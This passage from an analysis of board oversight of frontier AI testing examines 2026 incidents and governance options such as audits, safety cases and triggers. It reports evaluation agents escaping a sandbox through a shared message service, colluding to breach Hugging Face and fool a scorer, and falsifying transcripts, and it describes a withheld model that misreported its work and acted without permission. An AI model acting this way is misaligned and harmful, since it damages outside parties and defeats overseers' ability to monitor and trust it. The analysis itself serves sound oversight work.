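| Did staff follow them? | The safety committee reviews practices | An outside reviewer checks each year, and the board hears of suspected breaches each quarter | An unnamed body reviews governance | No audit | The company checks itself |
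| Could the tests have detected the danger? | Staff judge, and the safety committee can ask | Staff judge, with external reviewers in some cases | Staff judge, with optional outside advice | Staff judge, with optional outside advice | Staff judge, with optional outside advice |
| What do the results mean? | The Safety Advisory Group advises, executives decide and the safety committee can review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | No clear role for the board | No clear role for the board | No clear role for the board |
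| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Executives decide, but the safety committee can halt the release | The same two executives decide; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on competitors' risk | No clear role for the board | A leadership team decides | No clear role for the board |

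## What would each role have caught in 2026?

Running a safety evaluation can cause harm, though directors who discuss the results usually assume it didn't. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents the same month. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a new model because of how it had behaved in tests. These events allow a rough comparison of process and substantive oversight, though nobody can know what a more active board would have done.

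### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability. By the standards of the invented example, this was good elicitation.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test set. Agents working on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other in a shared software service, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the unsolved 198.

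METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Between 11 and 13 July they took passwords, private code and some internal data. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

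Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own tests until 20 July.

METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read raw transcripts and took no payment, although they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, and its own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's report and on journalists to learn how staff handled the warnings. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged independent investigations of such incidents that would also check whether a developer's fixes address the root causes.

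### Three missed warnings

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the attack. The last column of the table is hypothetical and assumes that the 72-hour deadline New York will set for reporting safety incidents also applied to the board.

| When | What staff learned | What they did | When directors would have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Let the work continue | 29 May, 43 days before the attack |
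| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using the message board and probing the internal network | Advised that the test need not stop | 30 June, 11 days before |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service | Took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew of, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 8 July, 3 days before |

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others.

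Earlier news wouldn't necessarily have led directors to act. In June the specialists on duty thought the test could safely go on, and most directors would probably have accepted that. A director who knew that agents had already got out once, in May, would have had better grounds to object.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July about the message board or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and another in June. A board that asked those leaders for a summary may therefore have received an honest but incomplete one.

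Months before the attack, two employees had also warned executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the company to release the models on time. The workers said the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

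Process oversight ought to catch this kind of complaint. A director needs no technical knowledge to understand that staff think nobody is watching the tests properly, or to see that a launch date is a poor answer to that concern. But she has to receive the complaint first, and the newspaper's account doesn't establish whether any director did.

### What directors could have asked beforehand

Before the summer, a board could have put these questions to management:

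1. Who checked that the test environment was isolated, and did anyone try to break out of it?
2. Who watches the tests while they run, and who can stop one?
3. Do the rules cover models that the company doesn't plan to release?
4. Which incidents must managers report to directors, and how soon?

The first question would have been useful only with its second half. OpenAI had designed the environment to be isolated, so a manager could have answered "yes" in good faith. But the agents could still reach a shared service that could reach the internet. OpenAI now plans to regularly attack its research systems with its own models to find such gaps.

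In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced it to the right evaluation, but no rule required them to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The June alert was genuine, so the new rule would presumably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack. A board could have asked for such a rule without knowing anything about hacking.

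When OpenAI tested its new monitoring on recordings of the incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. A better test came in September, when another model reached the internet during training. The system did not prevent this, but it flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

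The question about unreleased models might have been the most valuable, because developers' rules and directors' attention mostly focus on releases. The committee's power to halt a release could not have helped with a model that OpenAI never planned to release, though its power to require safeguards might have. European rules may not cover the model either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, begins with containing models during research and covers their release later.

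Standard procedures probably wouldn't have raised most of these questions. A safety framework mainly governs what a company does with a result. A reviewer using a checklist like the one in the invented example would have given the test good marks, because it had a written purpose and full elicitation. DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. When four developers have the same kind of failure, the cause is unlikely to be one careless team that skipped a step.

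Checking records is also less reliable when the model being tested can tamper with them. Agents in OpenAI's tests researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. A director who asks for logs should also ask whether the model could have altered them.

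### What a closer reading of results would have added

A director who studied evaluation results would have had some warning by June. METR had just reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, sometimes by exploiting its test environment. The director could have reasoned from this that a hacking test, in which the company removes safeguards, needed unusually strong barriers. Making that connection requires some understanding of the result, since a report that gave only Sol's time horizon would have contained nothing about barriers.

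She might also have asked whether the hacking test was valid. The test set's builders had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI looked into this after the attack. Asking about it earlier would have improved the measurement. Hardly anyone would have predicted that impossible tasks would drive agents to break out, so removing them to prevent a breakout would have been partly luck.

OpenAI's training had encouraged the behaviour too. Models sometimes received rewards after getting round obstacles in ways their trainers hadn't intended, and this became more common over time in one of the training runs behind the research model. A chart of that trend would have alarmed a director who understood it, but OpenAI discovered the trend only by reviewing old transcripts after the attack, so no board paper before then could have included it.

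On this evidence, process oversight would have helped more in July, provided it covered the safety of the tests themselves. Staff had already noticed the escapes, and the most useful missing measure was a rule for when to stop. Substantive oversight would have helped mainly by giving directors a reason to take the early warnings seriously.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Much less is public about Anthropic's incidents. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations that staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic described the models as having "gained unauthorized access" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

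A wrongly configured test is almost by definition a process problem. A second person checking the configuration before each hacking test might have prevented it, as might a trial run to confirm that the model couldn't reach anything outside the test environment. Directors could have asked for either, but they would have struggled to spot the error themselves, because a wrong setting rarely appears in a document that reaches a board.

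Anthropic disclosed the incidents more than three months after the earliest of these tests. If nobody noticed for most of that time, the company's main weakness was in monitoring, and a rule about telling directors quickly would have made no difference. If staff knew in April, the weakness was in reporting. Anthropic's directors now get quarterly updates that cover suspected breaches of its policy, but an escape during a test might not count as a breach.

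### Did directors know?

Little is publicly known about what the boards did. OpenAI writes that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership after it discovered the extent of the incident. It also writes that its fixes and investigation went through its established safety governance, which includes the board's Safety and Security Committee. This suggests that the committee reviewed the response, but doesn't establish when its members first heard of the agents' behaviour or whether they asked for any changes.

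Employees cited by DT Next said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If they are right, even a board that questioned Altman closely would have been asking the wrong person.

Marcus (2026) argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the board should be liable if it doesn't respond to the ignored warnings. The published facts don't establish the knowing failure that Delaware law requires for liability, because the directors may have heard nothing before 20 July. If so, shareholders would have to argue that the board had no real system for hearing about such incidents.

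Investigators may eventually learn what the committee knew from minutes and emails, as they did at Enron. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reports. By September the US Senate was investigating too (International Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026). Altman said in October that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026).

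### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users.

The model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in three respects: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. But it was better at finishing long, demanding tasks without help, and it gave up less easily. These details come from Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

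Unlike the July attack, this case required a decision about what the results meant. The tests had found the problem, and somebody had to decide whether it outweighed the improvement. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when it hits an obstacle.

Suppose the old model misreports its work in 2 tasks out of 100 and gives up on 20, while the new one misreports 4 and gives up on 8. If every failure counts equally, the new model is much better, with 12 failures against 22. If a false report is ten times as bad as giving up, the new model is worse, scoring 48 against 40. The two models score the same if a false report is six times as bad. The tests can't determine how much worse a false report is. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's actual results may have been more one-sided.

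A process-minded director could avoid choosing a weight by asking for a rule that no new model may be less honest than the last one or exceed its authority more often. That rule would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already included tests of obeying restrictions and avoiding deception, so the company had a baseline. But the rule would also block a model that scored slightly worse by chance, and it would let through a dangerous model whose predecessor was equally dangerous.

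After the July attack, OpenAI had reason to weigh persistence more carefully against honesty and restraint. It had trained the main model in that attack to be persistent, and it concluded in its report that persistence is valuable but can amplify bad behaviour. A director who had read that conclusion would have been less impressed by a model that rarely gives up but often exceeds its authority.

### Who made the decision?

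CBS News and Reporter.gr attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, with Jain explaining it. So do Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. None of them reports that the board's committee took part, or names the person who made the final choice.

Their silence is weak evidence that the committee played no part, because its proceedings are confidential. The announcement would have been the same whether managers decided alone and told the committee afterwards, the committee reviewed the results and agreed, or managers expected it to object and acted first.

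Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no outside authority took part. He gives OpenAI credit for it but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection would also apply if the directors had made the decision, since they are part of the company.

If managers did decide alone, the case is evidence that executives can judge results cautiously without directors. But they decided while investigators were examining the company and weeks after the Hugging Face report, when another embarrassing incident would have been unusually damaging. In April 2025, under less scrutiny, OpenAI's managers released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

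Nobody can check whether holding back GPT-6.1 Astra prevented any harm. The model might have caused serious damage, or it might only have annoyed users slightly by failing to ask permission. A board that wanted to learn from the decision would therefore have to judge it on the evidence managers had in September.

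## Can the two roles be combined?

OpenAI needed both measurement and judgement when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A board can have a hand in both without doing either in full. Four arrangements divide the work between directors and other people:

- Independent experts judge the results and report to the board.
- Managers write an argument that the model is safe enough, called a safety case, and directors probe it.
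- Directors check the process, and turn to the results only when a trigger fires.
- Directors may make a release decision more cautious but never less.

A developer could use several of these at once.

| Question | Expert review | Safety case | Triggers | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do procedures for testing exist? | Directors | Directors | Directors | Directors |
| Did staff follow them? | Auditors check and tell directors | Directors, from the records behind the argument | Directors, and a lapse is itself a trigger | Directors |
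| Could the tests have detected the danger? | The experts | Managers argue that they could, and directors probe | Staff, or directors with advice once a trigger fires | Staff, but directors can demand more tests |
| What do the results mean? | The experts | Managers explain, and directors probe | Staff, or directors with advice once a trigger fires | Staff, but directors can take a darker view |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Directors, advised by the experts | Directors | Managers, or directors once a trigger fires | Managers and directors must both say yes |

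### What banks call effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to predict, say, how many borrowers will default, and few bank directors can follow the mathematics. In 2011 two American supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advised banks on managing the danger of relying on a wrong model in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed.

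Critics of a model need good incentives, which are stronger when they work apart from the people who built it. They also need the technical skill to criticize the model and enough influence to get their objections acted on, so control staff could restrict a model's use. Directors approved the policy, reviewed it every year and kept the total risk from models within their tolerance. Internal auditors judged whether the critics were objective, competent and senior enough.

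A safety committee could copy this. A director who can't tell whether a biology test is sound can still find out who pays the reviewer, what the reviewer has done before, and what changed after the reviewer's last five objections. METR had ample skill when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no authority over the model's release.

Banks have a large advantage over AI developers because they can compare their forecasts with events. If a model estimates the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, the bank should exceed it two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. If it does so ten times, the model is probably wrong. A frontier developer can't test its forecasts of biological attacks this way. But it can check smaller predictions, such as how long a new filter will last before outsiders bypass it, and directors could ask managers to write these down before each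 release.

The supervisors replaced the guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps effective challenge but has no section on the board, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Frontier developers can still use the 2011 version, but they can't present it as what supervisors now expect of banks.

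### How deep should outside experts look?

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues grade outside audits by how much confidence they justify. Brundage heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

| Assurance level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying the model | Dangers that show up in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
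| 2, moderate | Months, with logs, internal records and interviews | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with access to all models and to decisions as managers make them | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
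| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as the peak of current practice and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think level 4 is infeasible today and call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR, that could carry out such audits, so they have some stake in the idea.

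The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters for a board. In the invented example, a level 1 auditor would probably take the company's word for how staff ran test B, while a level 2 auditor would rerun some of the tests and compare the results.

Money is a minor obstacle. At more than three major releases a year, a level 2 audit of each might cost $3 million to $4 million, which is little for a company with hundreds of millions in revenue. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a four-month audit would finish after the next model had come out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, do extra reviews after major events, and monitor the rest automatically. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when the system changed materially.

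In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators who are there all year could watch staff run a test and question the setup before anything went wrong. But people who work alongside a team for years may start to think like it. Embedded evaluators will give directors a source that managers can't filter if they can go straight to the safety committee, but only one more summary from management if they report to the head of research. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

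Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team that combines an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues don't think in-house auditors are independent enough on their own. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, adds in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments don't replace internal safety work.

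Expert review can fail when directors treat the experts' conclusion as the decision. A biologist can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but her training gives her no special authority on how much help the company should allow.

### Probing a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in dangerous industries have written them for decades. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the invented model, the smaller claims might be:

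1. The model gives an untrained person little help with biological weapons.
2. Where it would help, the filter stops the request.
3. Where the filter fails, staff notice the user and cut off access in time.

Test C undermines the claim that the model gives little help, so the argument has to rest on the filter and the staff. Suppose staff catch 90 per cent of dangerous requests. Management multiplies the filter's 2 per cent failure rate by the staff's 10 per cent and reports that only 0.2 per cent of dangerous requests go unnoticed. That is correct only if the two fail independently. If a request that looks like homework gets past both, the figure could be as high as 2 per cent, ten times what management reported. A director can find this weakness by asking what would make both safeguards fail at once.

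Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Ultimately, it would like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

OpenAI has taken up safety cases for training runs, which would cover models that a company never intends to release. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In a safety case, managers would have to state what that evidence was supposed to show, and directors could then ask how much would be enough.

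The Nimrod disaster is the standard warning about this method. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found the safety case full of errors. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

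The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. The safety case became a matter of paperwork. An outside company, QinetiQ, was supposed to provide independent advice, but supported the safety case without reading BAE's reports.

If a director had asked whether a safety case existed and whether an independent adviser supported it, the answer to both questions would have been yes. She would have learned more by asking how many hazards were still open, which takes no engineering knowledge. To find the fire risk itself, she would have needed an engineer looking for reasons the aircraft might be dangerous.

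Frontier developers could easily make the same assumption. "Our last model caused no disaster, and this one is similar" is the same kind of argument as "safe anyway", but based on months of experience instead of 30 years. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases". A board could go further and pay someone to write the strongest case against release, so that directors can compare the arguments for and against.

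The evidence could also be corrupt. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that analysts should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. This precaution is reasonable, since METR found that agents had falsified transcripts.

Preparing a safety case takes time from the specialists who best understand the model, and directors need time to read it properly. A safety case would probably be wasteful for a minor update.

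### Which events should call directors in?

A board can combine the two roles by mostly checking whether evaluations were properly done, while also keeping a written list of events, or triggers, that oblige it to look at the results, with advice if necessary.

Test scores alone make a poor list of triggers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that some OpenAI staff were using. The model failed in ways the company's tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring, then restored limited access. Unlike a trigger for high scores, a trigger for unexpected behaviour in use would have covered this.

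Uncertainty about a model's abilities can also be a trigger. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security for work on its Astra models because they "may have" a critical level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. These rules govern when managers must act, but a board could use the same events as its own triggers. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the board would have to keep its list up to date.

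Suppose the developer in the invented example had four triggers when management proposed the release:

| Trigger | What happened | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A required test is late, shortened or missing | Test B was late, with one attempt and no tools | Yes |
| The combined score reaches 50 | The average is a little over 45 | No |
| Any single score reaches 50 | Test C scored 57 | Yes |
| A tester or external reviewer objects in writing | Nobody has objected | No |

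The board's safety committee would then go through these steps:

1. The head of testing sends the scores to the committee and to management on the same day, so managers can't decide whether a trigger has fired.
2. Because of test B, the committee postpones the release and orders a proper run. So far it has only enforced the procedure.
3. Because of test C, the committee looks at the results. It hires a statistician, who finds that the volunteers' scores typically varied by about 20 points. With 24 volunteers, the true average could be anywhere from about 49 to 65. The 57 might be luck, but the model is probably above the threshold.
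4. A biologist advises that the volunteers' task was close enough to the dangerous work to count.
5. The committee treats the model as above the threshold and has 30 skilled testers attack the filter, with 50 tries each. Nine get through, or 30 per cent. Management had reported only that 2 per cent of single requests got through.
6. The directors decide whether they can accept that 30 per cent, given how many people one success could harm, or whether to spend two more months on the filter.

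Even if running test B properly satisfies the procedure, the trigger for test C remains unresolved until the committee addresses it.

This depends on the list having a trigger for single scores. If the list had included only the combined score, the 57 would have stayed in the appendix. Whoever writes the list has to know that a high score on one kind of help matters even when the others are low. So the board still has to judge substance, but it does so earlier, with no launch date approaching, and it should have expert help.

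A longer list of tests also produces more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of crossing each threshold by luck, and the tests are independent, three tests give a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and twelve tests give 46 per cent. At just over three releases a year, directors using twelve tests would face a false alarm once or twice a year, which they could handle. With fifty tests, nearly every release would set one off, and directors would probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

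Triggers work only if news of the events reaches the board. OpenAI's staff had noticed its agents misbehaving three times before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff who see a listed event won't know to report it if they don't know that the list exists. The committee also needs its statistician and biologist on call, because otherwise it would have to start looking for them just when managers most want a quick answer.

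### Directors who can only add caution

Under a caution-only rule, a release needs approval from both managers and directors, so either group can block it. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, which fits this rule. But OpenAI's board can also reverse a decision, so it could overrule managers who wanted to wait, which the rule would not allow.

In the invented example, directors under this rule could do everything the committee did with its triggers: count the 57 instead of the average, order a proper run of test B and insist on a better filter. The rule makes a difference when directors are pressed to release a model sooner. Suppose the framework counts the highest score, so the 57 puts the model over the threshold, and staff have begun two months of work on the filter. Then a rival announces a launch, and the chief executive asks the committee to approve the release now.

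1. He argues that 24 volunteers are too few. He may be right, but the directors can't waive the threshold for that reason.
2. They can order a bigger test. A hundred new volunteers take part, and the score is 49.
3. On the new test alone, the model is below the threshold. The average for all 124 volunteers is 50.5, which is above it.
4. No rule covers repeated tests, so the committee has to choose. Directors who may only add caution should use the 50.5, and the model waits for its filter.

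The rule lets directors accept new evidence but not a lower standard, and the example shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. Without a written rule for repeated tests, managers could keep testing until they got a score they liked.

The arrangement is easy to run because directors need only enough understanding to recognize a cause for concern. Its main drawback is delay, which can be serious if the model would have helped doctors or security researchers. As the earlier calculation with 100 models showed, accepting some needless delays can be worthwhile when they do much less harm than dangerous releases.

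Competition is the hardest problem for this rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by AiNews, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". A caution-only board couldn't approve looser requirements. A board that accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally could allow them, but only with the consent of someone who gains nothing from the release, such as a regulator, and never for a model that is waiting to launch.

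A strict rule could also lead to weaker thresholds from the start, because managers who know the board can never relax a threshold have a reason to propose a loose one. An annual review, with changes that apply only to models the company hasn't begun to train, would reduce that temptation.

### Should governments judge instead?

All four arrangements leave the final decision with the company. In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, argued in The Economist that this was a mistake. They had joined OpenAI's board with some optimism about its unusual structure, but their experience convinced them that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They wanted governments to start building effective regulation.

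Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's dismissal, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' claims and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming. Much of that reply concerns one man's conduct, but the case for regulation doesn't depend on it:

1. Directors answer to the company, while most of the people a model could harm are outside it.
2. A company that holds back a model on its own loses business to rivals.
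3. Directors can't bind their rivals, but a government can.

A government should therefore decide which models are too dangerous to release, even if every chief executive is honest.

By 2026 two of the companies had accepted much of this. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw models, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

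Their support makes some people suspicious. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Toner and McCauley themselves warned against regulation that shields early movers from competition. The suspicion is a good reason to look closely at who writes the rules, but it doesn't refute the argument about rivals.

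A stronger objection is that the science would be just as immature for a regulator. An agency that asked for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have got the same three numbers as OpenAI's directors. But the agency could make every developer run the same test, compare the results, and decide without any revenue at stake.

Governments are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Governments can loosen oversight too, as American bank supervisors did in April when they weakened their guidance on models.

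The FAA is a mixed precedent. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX before the two crashes, and had left much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees because it had too few specialists. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers in the same way at first. It would then need honest information from inside the company, which directors have had trouble getting.

Directors would still have work to do under a regulator. The law could set a minimum standard, and boards could set stricter ones. Directors would also be responsible for what happens before a model reaches the regulator. For example, an FAA-style inspection before launch wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
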